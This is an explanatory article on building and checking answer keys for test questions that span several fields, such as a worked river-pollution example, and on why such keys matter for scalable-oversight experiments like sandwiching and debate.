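# Building reliable answer keys for questions that need several kinds of expertise

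## Why some questions have no single competent judge

A test question's answer key is the answer that its makers record as correct and use for scoring. For most questions, one person who knows the subject can check the key. But some questions draw on two or more fields, and few people know all of those fields well enough to confirm the whole answer. Such questions matter in research on supervising artificial intelligence (AI), where experimenters need a correct key to find out whether people can accurately judge work beyond their own competence.

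Suppose a factory releases a solvent into a river for nine hours, and a town downstream draws its drinking water from that river. Does the water at the town's intake exceed the legal limit for the solvent?

A hydrologist can work out when solvent in a river will reach a water intake downstream, how far it will spread and how much clean water will dilute it. A chemist knows how fast the solvent evaporates or breaks down, and how much of it clings to the riverbed. A lawyer knows which limit applies to this water, and whether it governs each sample or an average over some period. A hydrologist shown the finished answer, "yes, it breaks the limit", can vouch for the arrival time and the dilution, but she can't confirm the answer itself because it also depends on the chemistry and the law.

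Someone also has to combine the specialists' findings, for example by applying the chemist's rate of loss over the hydrologist's travel time. This can go wrong even when every finding is right. The hydrologist may report the highest concentration that passes the intake, while the lawyer's limit may apply to an average over a much longer period. Comparing the two directly could give "yes" where the correct comparison gives "no". None of the three specialists would have made a mistake in their own field, and it is not obvious whose job it was to notice the mismatch.

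### The terms

An *item* is a test question with its answer key (or *label*) and, if it has one, its worked explanation. A *component claim* is a part of the answer that a specialist in one field can check alone, such as the hour the solvent arrives. The *joining step* is the reasoning that combines the component claims into the final answer, and it may fall outside every specialist's field. A *validator* is a person who answers or reviews an item to test it.

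*Label noise* is the share and pattern of items whose recorded answer is wrong or not well defined. The pattern matters because a few errors scattered at random across a test set do different damage from the same number of errors all in the joining step. An *oversight experiment* tests whether people, or weaker AI models, can correctly judge work beyond their own competence, using an answer key to measure success.

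### Three things that look alike

People often confuse three things that need different kinds of checking: a hard question in one field, a test set that covers many fields, and a single question that draws on several fields.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, includes one about how many paired tendons a certain small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Hardly anyone knows the answer, but a single specialist in bird anatomy can have all the knowledge needed to settle it, and a second can check the first one's answer.

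The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the same test set covers more than a hundred subjects, with mathematics making up 41% of the questions. Contributors state an academic subject for each question they submit, and reviewers pick out submissions in their own domain. Checking the whole collection therefore takes many experts, but the procedure treats each question as belonging to one field. GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has a similar structure. Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XDomainBench*, class it among the tests that probe knowledge in isolated fields, and they distinguish covering several subjects from combining the theories and constraints of several subjects within one problem.

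The river question is a *cross-field question*, meaning that answering it takes knowledge from two or more fields, a combination few people have. Some test sets contain many such questions. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence, such as spectra, gel images and microscope pictures, in chemistry, biology and materials science. Of these, 514 span more than one discipline. Across 28 AI models, average accuracy was 38.6% on the single-discipline questions and 32.0% on the others. Gong and colleagues also report a drop in performance, from 38.7% to 27.1%, as the number of domains in a problem-solving session rises from one to four.

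Han and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that combining disciplines makes extra demands on a model, though they grant that the number of subject labels on a question does not isolate its difficulty. Errors in the answer keys may also contribute. If keys are wrong more often on questions that cross fields, models will score lower on those questions even when they reason correctly. The averages cannot rule this out. How much of the gap it explains is unknown, and measuring it would require an independent check of the keys, including the steps that connect one field to another.

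It is often unclear whether the makers of such sets check the joining step. *ATLAS* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) presents about 800 original problems as cross-disciplinary, and three anonymous reviewers "in the same domain" checked each one. If a problem combines two fields, three reviewers from one of them lack the same expertise, and adding a fourth from that field would not supply it. Han and colleagues had at least two experts "in the relevant domain" check each question, a phrase that fits single-discipline questions better than the other 514. *BioPhys-Bridge* (2026) comes closer to testing the joins themselves by following a chain from a measurement to a physical model, and from there to a biological mechanism and a scientific decision.

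Some questions are easier to divide among specialists than the river question. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider tasks that no single person can verify. They give the example of a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease but can say that it is not cardiovascular. Each possible answer there belongs to one field, so each specialist can at least rule one out. (Yin and colleagues derived their specialist judgements from existing answer keys, so it remains open how reliably real specialists would do this.) The possible answers to the river question are "yes" and "no", and neither belongs to the chemist. Each field supplies only part of the reasoning, so none can rule out an answer without the others.

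GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are the best-documented test sets of expert difficulty, and they are useful to anyone building an answer key for cross-field questions. But they consist mostly of hard single-field questions, so only some of their lessons carry over. Their lessons about wording questions clearly and having one specialist review another's work should apply more or less directly to component claims. The reassurance of having a second expert work through the entire question and reach the same answer does not carry over. For the river question, it is hard to find even one expert who could work through the whole problem.

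### Why oversight research needs such questions

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Experiments on it have two competing requirements: the experimenter must know the correct answer to each question, but the overseer, the person or weaker model judging the AI's answer, must not. The experimenter needs the correct answer to check the overseer's verdict, but if the overseer already knew it, a correct verdict would show only that prior knowledge.

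The first demand is easy to violate by accident. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran two question-answering tasks with five participants each. In both tasks, one participant did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on specialised exam questions) and also beat the AI model's best result. Bowman and colleagues excluded these two participants from the results because they probably already had the knowledge the model was meant to supply.

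Their study used a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-expert participants but less capable than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable answers with the model's help. The experts take no part until the end, when they score the result.

Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by scoring answers against the existing keys of two published test sets instead of using experts. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. These figures all measure agreement with the published keys. Pilot runs revealed recurring formatting errors in one of the test sets, and its maintainers fixed the most systematic ones before the experiment. Using published keys saves a great deal of money and time, but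 it makes the experiment depend on whatever checks other people made for another purpose.

Experimenters can test *debate*, a method of oversight, in the same way. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. The hope is that each debater will expose the flaws in the other's case, so that the judge can reach a verdict the judge could not have reached alone.

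The largest recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which collected 507 decisions from human judges across all its experiments. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that the general public is unlikely to know well. Judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. With *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. Random guessing would give 50%, so the judges were still far from reliable after the debates. Here too, the experimenters decided in advance which statement was true, so the result is only as reliable as that decision.

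An experimenter can also do without a key. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) describes debates over subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters have a correct answer to appeal to, and notes that earlier experiments had mostly used questions with an established answer. Without a key, an experimenter can still observe which side persuades the judge but cannot measure whether the judge ended up right.

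Hard single-field questions can meet both demands, and GPQA was written with this use in mind. Cross-field questions are useful partly because they resemble the problems supervisors are likely to face. *IDRBench* (2025) observes that science has split into specialised areas that people find increasingly difficult to combine, and Yin and colleagues expect future models to take on problems too technical or too cross-disciplinary for any one person to verify fully. Even a leading hydrologist is a non-expert on such problems. An experiment with the river question could therefore use capable specialists as overseers, which seems closer to how an organisation would supervise an advanced system than using laypeople.

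Experimenters are also running short of suitable questions. Sandwiching needs a task on which the model still makes mistakes that experts would not. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which strategies for assisting human judges brought no overall advantage, and concludes that helping judges outperform a model that is already highly accurate is not trivial. When Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for test sets for a debate experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they found most of them "either saturated or noisily labeled" (current models already score near the top on a saturated test set). They chose programming problems and grid puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Models may have more room for error on cross-field questions, but no program can check how a drinking-water limit applies to a nine-hour release, so people have to establish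 the answer key in parts.

### True, agreed and recorded

A question can have a true answer, an answer that experts agree on, and an answer recorded in a file. These are usually the same and are easy to confuse. For the river question, the true answer follows from the stated facts and the law in force. The agreed answer is the one the hydrologist, the chemist and the lawyer would accept after looking into it. The recorded answer is the "yes" or "no" in the data file, which the question's writer may have typed before anyone else saw it.

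Humanity's Last Exam did not require reviewers to verify the full accuracy of each solution, because so many submissions were highly specialised. Reviewers mainly checked whether each question followed the guidelines. At that stage, the answer key for many questions was therefore one contributor's answer with some editorial review. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI later estimated, from audits of samples, an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set.

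That figure is not an error rate, and the true error rate could be higher or lower. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the evidence needed to confirm the key, such as a decades-old paper, so treating every lone dissent as a sign of error would have flagged some sound answers. Other questions rest on contributors' own laboratory experience, which outsiders have trouble verifying from the literature, so an answer may be true even if only its author can confirm it. Two experts can also agree on a wrong answer because they learned the same mistaken rule. And for some multiple-choice questions, the recorded answer is meant only to be the most plausible of the options, so a reviewer may reject it just because it isn't the right answer to the question when asked without options.

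When a question spans several fields, "the experts agree" is ambiguous. Two bird anatomists who agree about the hummingbird have both worked through the same problem. The hydrologist, the chemist and the lawyer have each approved a different component claim, and none of them has approved the final "yes". If whoever combined the claims compared a peak value with a limit that applies to an average, the file will contain a wrong answer even though all three experts honestly approved their own claims.

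## Writing the question and choosing what will settle it

The writer of the river question has to decide what would make "yes" correct before asking anyone to approve that answer. The basis can be any of five things: an expert's judgement, a proof or calculation, a measurement, a published source, or the way the writer constructed the question. Most cross-field questions need more than one of these, because whatever settles the chemistry may leave the legal part open.

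### What can settle an answer

Expert judgement can settle the widest range of questions, including those that no one has measured and no book covers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) relies on it heavily and asked contributors for specific answers that experts in the domain would accept. Later checkers can't assess the reasoning behind an answer given alone, so HLE also required a detailed explanation of each solution. On a cross-field question, each specialist's judgement may also not cover the step that connects the fields.

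A proof or calculation is easier to check, since anyone with the training can redo it. It is also the natural way to settle the joining step, because only arithmetic remains once the specialists have established the river's flow, the rate at which the solvent disappears and the rule for applying the limit. Its weak point is its inputs and assumptions. A calculation that assumes the solvent mixes evenly across the river will give a precise but wrong figure if the plume keeps to one bank. Requiring answers that a program can check also limits what one can ask. In *SciDocBench*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 124 questions about scientific papers, covering 19 kinds of task. For a much larger set of training questions, they chose 14 kinds of task whose answers they could verify at scale.

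Someone could also take samples at the intake. A measurement, or a later outcome, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and it covers the joining step too, because it records the combined effect of everything happening in the real river. But sampling takes time and money, and it answers a slightly different question. A sample shows what happened that week, with that week's rain, while the question is about what follows from the stated facts. Measurements are also hard for outsiders to repeat, a problem shared by HLE answers that come from contributors' own unpublished research.

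An answer from a published source is the easiest to check, because a reader need only open the source. *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) bases 3,465 questions about classical Islamic scholarship on 35 recognised works. A key built this way records only what is written in a particular work, and the work may be mistaken or out of date. People and models can also look up published answers, so HLE's organisers tried to remove questions that could be answered this way. They found those that a model answered correctly with a search tool but incorrectly without one, then inspected each by hand.

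This last problem is less serious than it seems for cross-field questions. A handbook may give the solvent's evaporation rate and a regulation may give the limit, but no one may have published the two together. HLE's rules accept non-trivial syntheses of published information as well as original work. Published sources can therefore settle many component claims without revealing the final answer.

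### Answers made by construction

The remaining option is to start with a sound piece of work and introduce an error at a chosen place. The builder knows where the error is, so they already have the answer key. For example, the builder could take a worked answer to the river question that the specialists have approved and change one line so that it compares the peak concentration with a limit on the yearly average. The builder can then ask which version is sounder.

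In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) produced 1,858 such pairs from published machine-learning research. They started with papers that three leading conferences had singled out between 2024 and 2026, using that selection as a rough proxy for good experiments. A language model extracted the facts of a chosen experiment into a structured list, marked missing details as unspecified, and then rewrote the list as a proposal of about a thousand words. Further model calls checked the list against the paper and the proposal against the list. Candidates that failed were repaired once and dropped if they failed again.

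To make the flawed twin, the model planned a single flaw, then edited the proposal to introduce it. In one example, which validators saw as practice, the researchers tune a model's settings on the same data later used to score it, which inflates the result. The median edit changes 2% of the text. Language models then screened the pairs again. They rejected a pair if the edited detail matched some other experiment in the paper, if a single experiment would satisfy both versions, if a reader would need the source paper to see the flaw, or if odd wording gave the flawed version away. Finally, Ebadian and colleagues dropped pairs that a group of models already got right whichever version came first.

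The key for every pair is the original design. The original does not have to be perfect, because the key is correct as long as the edited version is worse in the respect that changed. That is easier to defend than saying that the original experiment is sound.

It still fails fairly often. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning check 210 items, one person per item. Of these validators, 83 came from an annotation company and nine were expert contractors who had finished or nearly finished doctorates. Each validator first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged the item valid, ambiguous or invalid. They judged 27 items ambiguous and 17 invalid. The sample deliberately included many items that strong models had failed. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the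 benchmark is valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%.

In most of the 44 cases, the validator agreed that the edit changed the method, but the altered design looked like a defensible alternative or a trade-off rather than a clearly worse experiment. Other items left out a detail that the comparison depended on, gave a wrong or speculative reason why the change was harmful, or contained a real flaw too small to matter. Constructing items this way lets the builder know what changed and where, but experts still have to judge whether the change does harm. Ebadian and colleagues acknowledge that for some design choices even expert judgement may not be enough, and someone might have to run both experiments and compare the results.

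The 86% may also be too high. In the blind stage, validators picked the original design in only 123 of 210 cases. They preferred the tampered design in 73, and in 46 of those they called the item valid after reading the intended flaw. The explanation may have shown them something they had missed, as it should with a hard item, but an explanation given with the official answer is persuasive whether or not it is right. With one validator per item, it is hard to tell how much validators learned from the explanation and how much they deferred to it. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating the blind choices as a measure of human performance, because that stage served mainly to make validators study the designs. More reassuringly, when the blind choice matched the key, 93% of items passed and none was judged invalid.

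One advantage of construction for cross-field questions is that the builder can deliberately put the error in the step that joins the fields. The original must be sound, or at least any other faults must appear in both versions. Planted errors are also tidier than natural ones. A real proposal may have several weaknesses that interact, and it comes without a corrected version to show where to look.

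### Making the answer determinate

The question must have only one answer, whichever of these settles it, and the river question as it stands does not. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the factory releases 90 kilograms of solvent at a steady rate over nine hours into a river flowing at 50 cubic metres per second. If the solvent mixes fully across the river, and none of it evaporates or spreads out along the river's length, the water passing the intake will contain about 56 micrograms per litre for nine hours. Suppose the limit is 5 micrograms per litre.

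If the limit applies to every sample, the answer is yes. If it applies to the true average over a year, the answer is no, because nine hours of contamination average out to about 0.06 micrograms per litre. If the regulator computes the yearly average from four quarterly samples, and one was taken during those nine hours while the others were clean, the average is about 14 and the answer is yes. The specialists could therefore agree on every physical fact and still record different keys.

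The writer therefore has to state the conditions, the units, the point of measurement (river water at the intake, or treated water at the tap) and how to average the measurements. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a list of rules with the same purpose, which HLE's reviewers used. Under these rules, questions about law need a date, such as "as of 2024". Writers must explain non-standard jargon and give numerical answers to no more than two or three decimal places. Each question must have a single, objectively correct answer, which rules out asking for an explanation of why something is so or asking what is ethical.

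When the keyed answer to a multiple-choice question is only the most plausible of the options, as in some HLE questions, it seems safer to ask which option the evidence supports best.

Stating everything in a question can give away part of the answer. If a river question spells out the quarterly sampling rule, the solver gets the legal part of the answer and much of the joining step. The writer can avoid this by naming the regulation and its date without describing its contents. The question still has one definite answer, but the solver has to know or find out what the regulation requires.

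Gaben and colleagues use much the same device where recognised authorities in their field can give different and equally valid answers to one broad question. Their rule, "pluralism control", requires the writer to name in the question the source, author or school whose answer is wanted, so a question about a point of law becomes one about what a particular school holds. The same rule would work for two accepted models of how rivers mix, or two countries' drinking-water standards. It does not by itself settle the joining step, because a writer can name one authority for the hydrology and another for the law and still leave open how hourly concentrations turn into the quarterly samples that count under the law.

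Some questions still have several right answers after this treatment. For 32 of their open-ended questions, Gaben and colleagues listed the acceptable answers and how many of them a complete response must contain. This is better than arbitrarily choosing one right answer and marking the others wrong.

Rules of this kind miss some errors. Before their formal evaluation, Gaben and colleagues had experts re-examine 462 items that automatic screening had flagged. The experts corrected 112 of them, or 3.2% of the whole set. They reworded 82 questions and revised 78 recorded answers, which means that many items needed both changes. Twelve multiple-choice items had the wrong option marked as correct. Experts had written or edited all of these questions from named books and had already reviewed them once.

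A key is also easier to check later if the writer records where the evidence is. Each item in SciDocBench has an *evidence locator*, the page, section, figure, table, equation or other part of the document where a reader can verify the answer. A reviewer other than the author then checks that the question is answerable and the recorded answer is correct. For the river question, each component claim needs its own locator. The step that joins the claims may not appear in any source, in which case the writer has to set out the derivation line by line. Any claim without a locator or a derivation rests on somebody's judgement alone, so a later checker can start with those claims.

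### How Humanity's Last Exam collected its questions

To get thousands of difficult questions from specialists, HLE's organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. They also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted. Nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions took part.

A contributor first had to test each question on several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model could answer correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. GPT-4o also graded the responses automatically by comparing each one with the contributor's own answer.

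The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions stumped the models and went to human reviewers. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, about 6,000 of these became candidates, and the organisers published 2,500 and kept another set private.

The reviewers held graduate degrees. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor write a closed, well-formed question. In the second round, organisers and the more thorough reviewers selected which questions to include. Phan and colleagues estimated three to five minutes per review. They instructed reviewers to check whether the answer made sense, but excused them from this check if they lacked the background or would need more than five minutes to solve the problem.

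Five minutes is enough to notice a missing unit or an undated law. It is not enough to rework a graduate-level problem, and on a question like the river one it might not get a reviewer to the end of a single specialist's part. The organisers had reason to economise, with 13,000 questions to read. But it meant that the models had tested every question for difficulty before any independent person had necessarily tested its answer. (The organisers' audits of samples, and their invitation to the public to report errors, came on top of this review.)

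Contributors could also revise a question and try again. When a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to revise the question, for example by adding more options. This is a sensible way to screen out lucky guesses, but each revision adds to the chance that the models fail because the wording has become unclear.

### What a filter for model failure does to the keys

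A model fails HLE's check whenever its response differs from the contributor's key, which can happen because the model is wrong or because the model is right and the key is wrong.

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and 50 of the keys (5%) are wrong. If the models answer 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, the filter removes those 760 and leaves 190. The models will rarely give the same wrong answer as a mistaken contributor. If they do so 5% of the time, the filter removes only two or three of the questions with wrong keys and leaves about 47. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 20% of the roughly 237 remaining questions because the filter removes most of the sound questions but very few of the flawed ones.

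In general, let *w* be the share of submitted keys that are wrong, *a* the share of sound items on which the models match the key, and *m* the share of wrong keys that they match. Then, among the items that survive,

share with wrong keys = *w*(1 − *m*) / [*w*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.19) = 0.20. The share rises steeply with *a*, so it gets worse as models improve. If the models answered half of the sound items correctly, 9% of the survivors would have wrong keys; if they answered 95% correctly, half would. To keep the final share at 5% with *a* at 80%, only about 1.1% of the submitted keys could be wrong. Cross-field questions are likely to start from a higher *w*, because their writers are working partly outside their own fields. If 15% of the submitted keys were wrong and the models behaved as before, 46% of the survivors would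 have wrong keys.

This formula can't give HLE's actual error rate, even though about 19% of HLE's logged attempts got past the models, close to the 24% of questions that survive in the example. Several attempts may belong to one question, and the share of wrong keys among them is unknown. The value of *m* will also vary. If a common misconception leads the contributor and the models to the same wrong answer, the filter will remove the question. The wrong keys that survive will tend to come from slips the models did not make, such as comparing a peak with a limit on an average.

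Ebadian and colleagues provide evidence of the effect, because their validators judged both items the models had failed and items they had passed. Validators found 93% of items valid when the three strongest models all chose the original design in both orders, and 66% when none of the three did. A builder who kept only the items all three models failed would have a test set in which about a third of the items were ambiguous or invalid, compared with an estimated 14% in the whole benchmark. The groups are small, at 41 and 79 items, but the gap is large and in the direction the formula predicts.

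Even so, most items that models fail are sound, so model failure is a good reason to recheck a key but not to discard it. Two-thirds of those 79 items were sound. Gaben and colleagues flagged 462 items, partly because two leading models had scored poorly on them, and the experts left 350 unchanged.

There is still a strong case for filtering. When the organisers began HLE, leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular older test of academic knowledge, and a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. Oversight experiments also need questions that models get wrong. The filter also saves experts' time. In the example, it puts about 47 of the 50 wrong keys into a pile of 237 items, so an expert reviewing that pile would find a mistake in about one item in five, compared with one in twenty in the original 1,000. The filter does harm when the items are used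 without that review, or when someone takes a model's failure as evidence that a question is good. Phan and colleagues say that questions that defeat models are not necessarily of high quality, and give this as the reason for their two rounds of human review. They also note that the models' low scores on HLE partly result from the filter.

Wu and colleagues use a gentler rule. They test each question on four models and remove it only if all four answer correctly. If that removed half of the sound items in the example and none of those with wrong keys, about 10% of the remaining items would have wrong keys, instead of 20%. The set would be easier, since many of its questions would be ones that only one or two models got wrong. When all four models fail, Wu and colleagues require someone to confirm independently that the evidence is sufficient, the recorded answer is stable and the requested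 output is unambiguous. This focuses the extra checking on the questions most likely to have wrong keys. On a cross-field item, that person also has to check the joining step, which takes far longer than five minutes.

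## Dividing the answer among specialists

The writer of a cross-field answer can divide it into parts that single specialists can check, so that nobody has to check the whole. The writer lists the component claims, assigns each to a field, and records the conditions it assumes. The writer then adds a separate claim stating how these combine into the answer, and finds someone to check it. These last two tasks are easy to skip because by then every specialist has approved a part and the answer looks finished.

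### The river question in parts

To divide the river question, its writer needs fixed figures. The ones used here are imaginary, like the earlier ones, but describe a smaller release and a different limit. The factory releases about 65 kilograms of solvent over nine hours, which gives a concentration of 40 micrograms per litre (µg/L) once mixed across the river. The water takes two days to reach the intake and stays at 10 °C. The solvent's half-life, the time in which half of it disappears, is 2 days at 20 °C and 4 days at 10 °C. The limit is a 24-hour mean of 10 µg/L.

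The journey lasts half of a four-day half-life, so the concentration on arrival is

40 × 2^(−2/4) = 28.3 µg/L

Solvent passes the intake for nine hours and clean water for the other fifteen, so the 24-hour mean is

28.3 × 9/24 = 10.6 µg/L

The answer is "Yes, the water exceeds the limit." The table lists the claims behind this answer and the specialist who has agreed to check each one.

| Claim | Conditions it assumes | Hydrologist | Chemist | Lawyer |
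|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without losses, water at 40 µg/L would pass the intake for nine hours, two days after the release | Full mixing across the river, no spreading along it | checks | | |
| The half-life is 2 days at 20 °C and 4 days at 10 °C | Open, moving water | | checks | |
| The limit is 10 µg/L | Mean over any 24 hours, river water at the intake, law in force on a stated date | | | checks |
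| Joining step, part 1: the 4-day half-life applies, so 28.3 µg/L arrives | River at 10 °C for the whole journey | | | |
| Joining step, part 2: the figure to compare with the limit is 28.3 × 9/24 = 10.6 µg/L | No solvent in the other fifteen hours | | | |

The last two rows are empty. A list of approvals alone would have shown three signatures and no gap. The chemist can check the first part of the joining step once the hydrologist has supplied the river's temperature. For the second part, the lawyer can confirm the averaging rule and the hydrologist can confirm that the water before and after the plume is clean. So each specialist should check both their own claim and how the joining step uses it. One named person, the *integrator*, then takes responsibility for the whole derivation.

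The temperature is easy to miss. If the writer asks a chemist only for "the half-life", the chemist might well give the value at 20 °C, and that answer would be true. With that value, the concentration on arrival is 20 µg/L, the mean is 7.5, and the recorded answer becomes "no".

Comparing the peak of 28.3 with the limit gives the right answer, "yes", for the wrong reason. Making both mistakes also gives "yes", since 20 is more than 10. The writer should therefore record 10.6 µg/L and its derivation along with the "yes".

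The writer can also use the calculation to find how precise each claim has to be. The mean is only 6% above the limit. If the half-life were below about 3.4 days, or the journey took longer than about 2.3 days, the answer would be "no". A chemist's estimate of "roughly four days" may therefore be too imprecise to settle the question. It helps to work out how much each value could change before the answer does, and to ask the specialist whether the claim is that precise.

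If it isn't, the writer can state the value in the question or move the limit. With a limit of 5 µg/L, the answer would be "yes" at either half-life. But the question would then no longer test whether the solver had noticed the temperature, so it would be somewhat easier as well as less fragile.

The conditions column matters just as much for the law. Suppose the limit applied to each calendar day instead of any 24 hours. A day's mean would then exceed 10 µg/L only if about eight and a half of the nine hours fell on that day. If the plume arrived an hour before midnight, neither day would break the limit. The lawyer knows which rule applies and the hydrologist knows when the solvent arrives, but neither has a particular reason to ask the other.

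Other conditions matter less than a specialist might expect. For example, solvent usually spreads out along a river as it travels. This lowers the peak concentration but hardly changes the 24-hour mean, as long as the whole plume still passes within 24 hours. A careful hydrologist would object to ignoring the spreading, and only someone who knows how the lawyer will use the figure can see that the objection does not affect the answer.

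### Treating the join as a claim that could be false

The same idea appears in work on research proposals that borrow from another field. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that similar terms can hide incompatible concepts, ways of measuring and standards of evidence. It describes a system, BLAZE, that keeps a written record of every proposed transfer between fields. The record contains the assumption in the original field, its counterpart in the new one, any mismatch between the concepts, the evidence the new field would require, and a test that would lead everyone to reject the transfer.

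For the river, the assumption might be that the solvent disappears during the two-day journey at the rate measured in a laboratory. But the laboratory "half-life" may cover only chemical breakdown, while solvent in a river also evaporates and sticks to the bed. The evidence needed would be a half-life for moving water at 10 °C. Samples from two points on the river could test the assumption, because a loss between them much larger or smaller than expected from the laboratory rate would show that the rate does not apply.

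In BLAZE, experts from both fields decide whether the transfer is valid, and a majority vote can't settle a substantive disagreement. The connection stays provisional until they agree on an acceptable test. The same rule seems right for answer keys, because two hydrologists outvoting one chemist about a half-life would be little evidence that the chemist was wrong. BLAZE acknowledges that these arrangements do not establish reliable transfer between fields in general.

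*Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a large trial of checking links one by one. It contains 235 questions about figures in scientific papers. Each question has a diagram of the statements that lead from the figures to the conclusion, with a link wherever one statement supports another. A language model drafted the diagrams. An expert from the matching discipline and a senior reviewer then checked every question, including each link in its diagram, and a second senior reviewer settled disagreements.

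The reviewers rejected 25 of 260 tasks. In the remaining 235, they revised 25% of the 897 evidence statements, 15% of the 2,336 links and 24 (10%) of the final answers. They changed something in 90 tasks, so at least 66 needed corrections even though their final answers stayed the same. Many of these corrections were small, such as a reworded statement or a redrawn box around part of a figure. Still, a reviewer who checked only final answers would have had no reason to examine those tasks further.

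Li and colleagues' results apply only partly to cross-field questions. Every task comes from a single paper that already contains the argument, so reviewers could compare the diagram with a published text. Many of the links probably stay within one discipline. No published text contains the argument for the river question, so the integrator has to judge whether the steps are true as well as whether they match a source.

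One of their experiments with AI models suggests that combining the evidence is difficult in itself. When eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, received all the expert-written evidence statements, even the best one answered only 69.1% of the hardest tasks correctly.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose each of the three component claims in the river question has a 95% chance of being correct and the joining step has a 90% chance. If errors occur independently, the chance that everything is correct is

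0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.77

Even when each specialist honestly reports being 95% sure, almost a quarter of such items will contain a mistake. With six component claims instead of three, the share of items without a mistake falls to 66%.

The 90% is a guess. Errors seem more likely in the joining steps, where no one is fully expert, but Li and colleagues' reviewers revised links less often than evidence statements. That may only mean that links within a single paper are easier to get right than links between fields. Nobody seems to have measured the error rate of joining steps in a set of cross-field questions.

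The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. If the question is ambiguous, all three specialists may misread it, and a careless writer will probably be careless about several claims in the same item. Errors then fall on fewer items, which leaves more items entirely correct. With the reliabilities above, the share of fully correct items could reach 90% if every component error fell on an item whose joining step was also wrong. If no two errors fell on the same item, the share would be 75%, so the 77% calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case.

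Li and colleagues' review gives some evidence of this clustering. A typical task in their dataset has eight links. If faults had struck 15% of links at random, only 27% of tasks that size would have been free of faults. But 62% of the tasks they kept needed no changes, and the figure is still 56% if the 25 rejected tasks are counted as faulty. Multiplying the reliabilities of the links would therefore have greatly underestimated the share of fault-free tasks in this dataset.

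Checking is less effective when the same thing can mislead both the specialist and the checker. A second chemist who consults the same handbook as the first will find the same half-life at 20 °C and approve the same wrong answer.

A yes-or-no answer can be right even when the reasoning behind it contains a mistake, as the peak comparison shows. If half of the faulty items reached the right answer by luck, about 89% of the answer keys would be correct, although only 77% of the items had fully sound reasoning. An experimenter who scores only the final answer would care mainly about the 89%, but one who shows the worked explanation to overseers, or uses it to judge an AI model's reasoning, needs the 77% figure.

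The same arithmetic helps decide where to assign a second reviewer. Suppose this person catches and corrects half of the errors in whatever they check. Checking one component claim raises the share of fully correct items from 77% to 79%, while checking the joining step raises it to 81%. Assigning a second specialist to each of the three component claims would raise it to 83%, but with three times the effort. So if joining steps are the least reliable part, the first spare reviewer should check them.

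### Who should do the joining

There are broadly three ways to staff such an item. One author trained in all the relevant fields can write every part and combine them, specialists can write the item together, or they can work separately and hand their claims to an integrator.

A person trained in both chemistry and hydrology would probably see at once that the half-life depends on the river's temperature, but such people are hard to find. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) argues that writing a test set for AI already takes four kinds of expertise that "almost never sit in the same person": knowledge of the subject, machine-learning engineering, statistics and running software reliably. The paper asserts this without counting such people, and its claim is about building a test, while the river question also needs knowledge of several subjects. Even if one person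 can write the answer, a second person with the same rare training has to check it.

Co-authors can ask each other questions as they write, so the chemist is likely to hear about the cold river early. But they lose some independence. Each may accept the other's claims out of politeness or lack of time, and once they have agreed on a joining step, neither is well placed to look for its faults, so they need an outsider to check it.

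Specialists who work separately keep their judgements independent, and the writer can replace or add a specialist without starting again. The answer then depends heavily on the integrator, who combines their work. The integrator must know enough about each field to ask, for example, which temperature a half-life refers to, so a project manager who only copies the approved figures into a formula is not enough.

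No study appears to have compared the three arrangements on the same questions. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where boards of specialists diagnose interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. A clinician examines the patient, a radiologist reads the scans, and a pathologist looks at the tissue.

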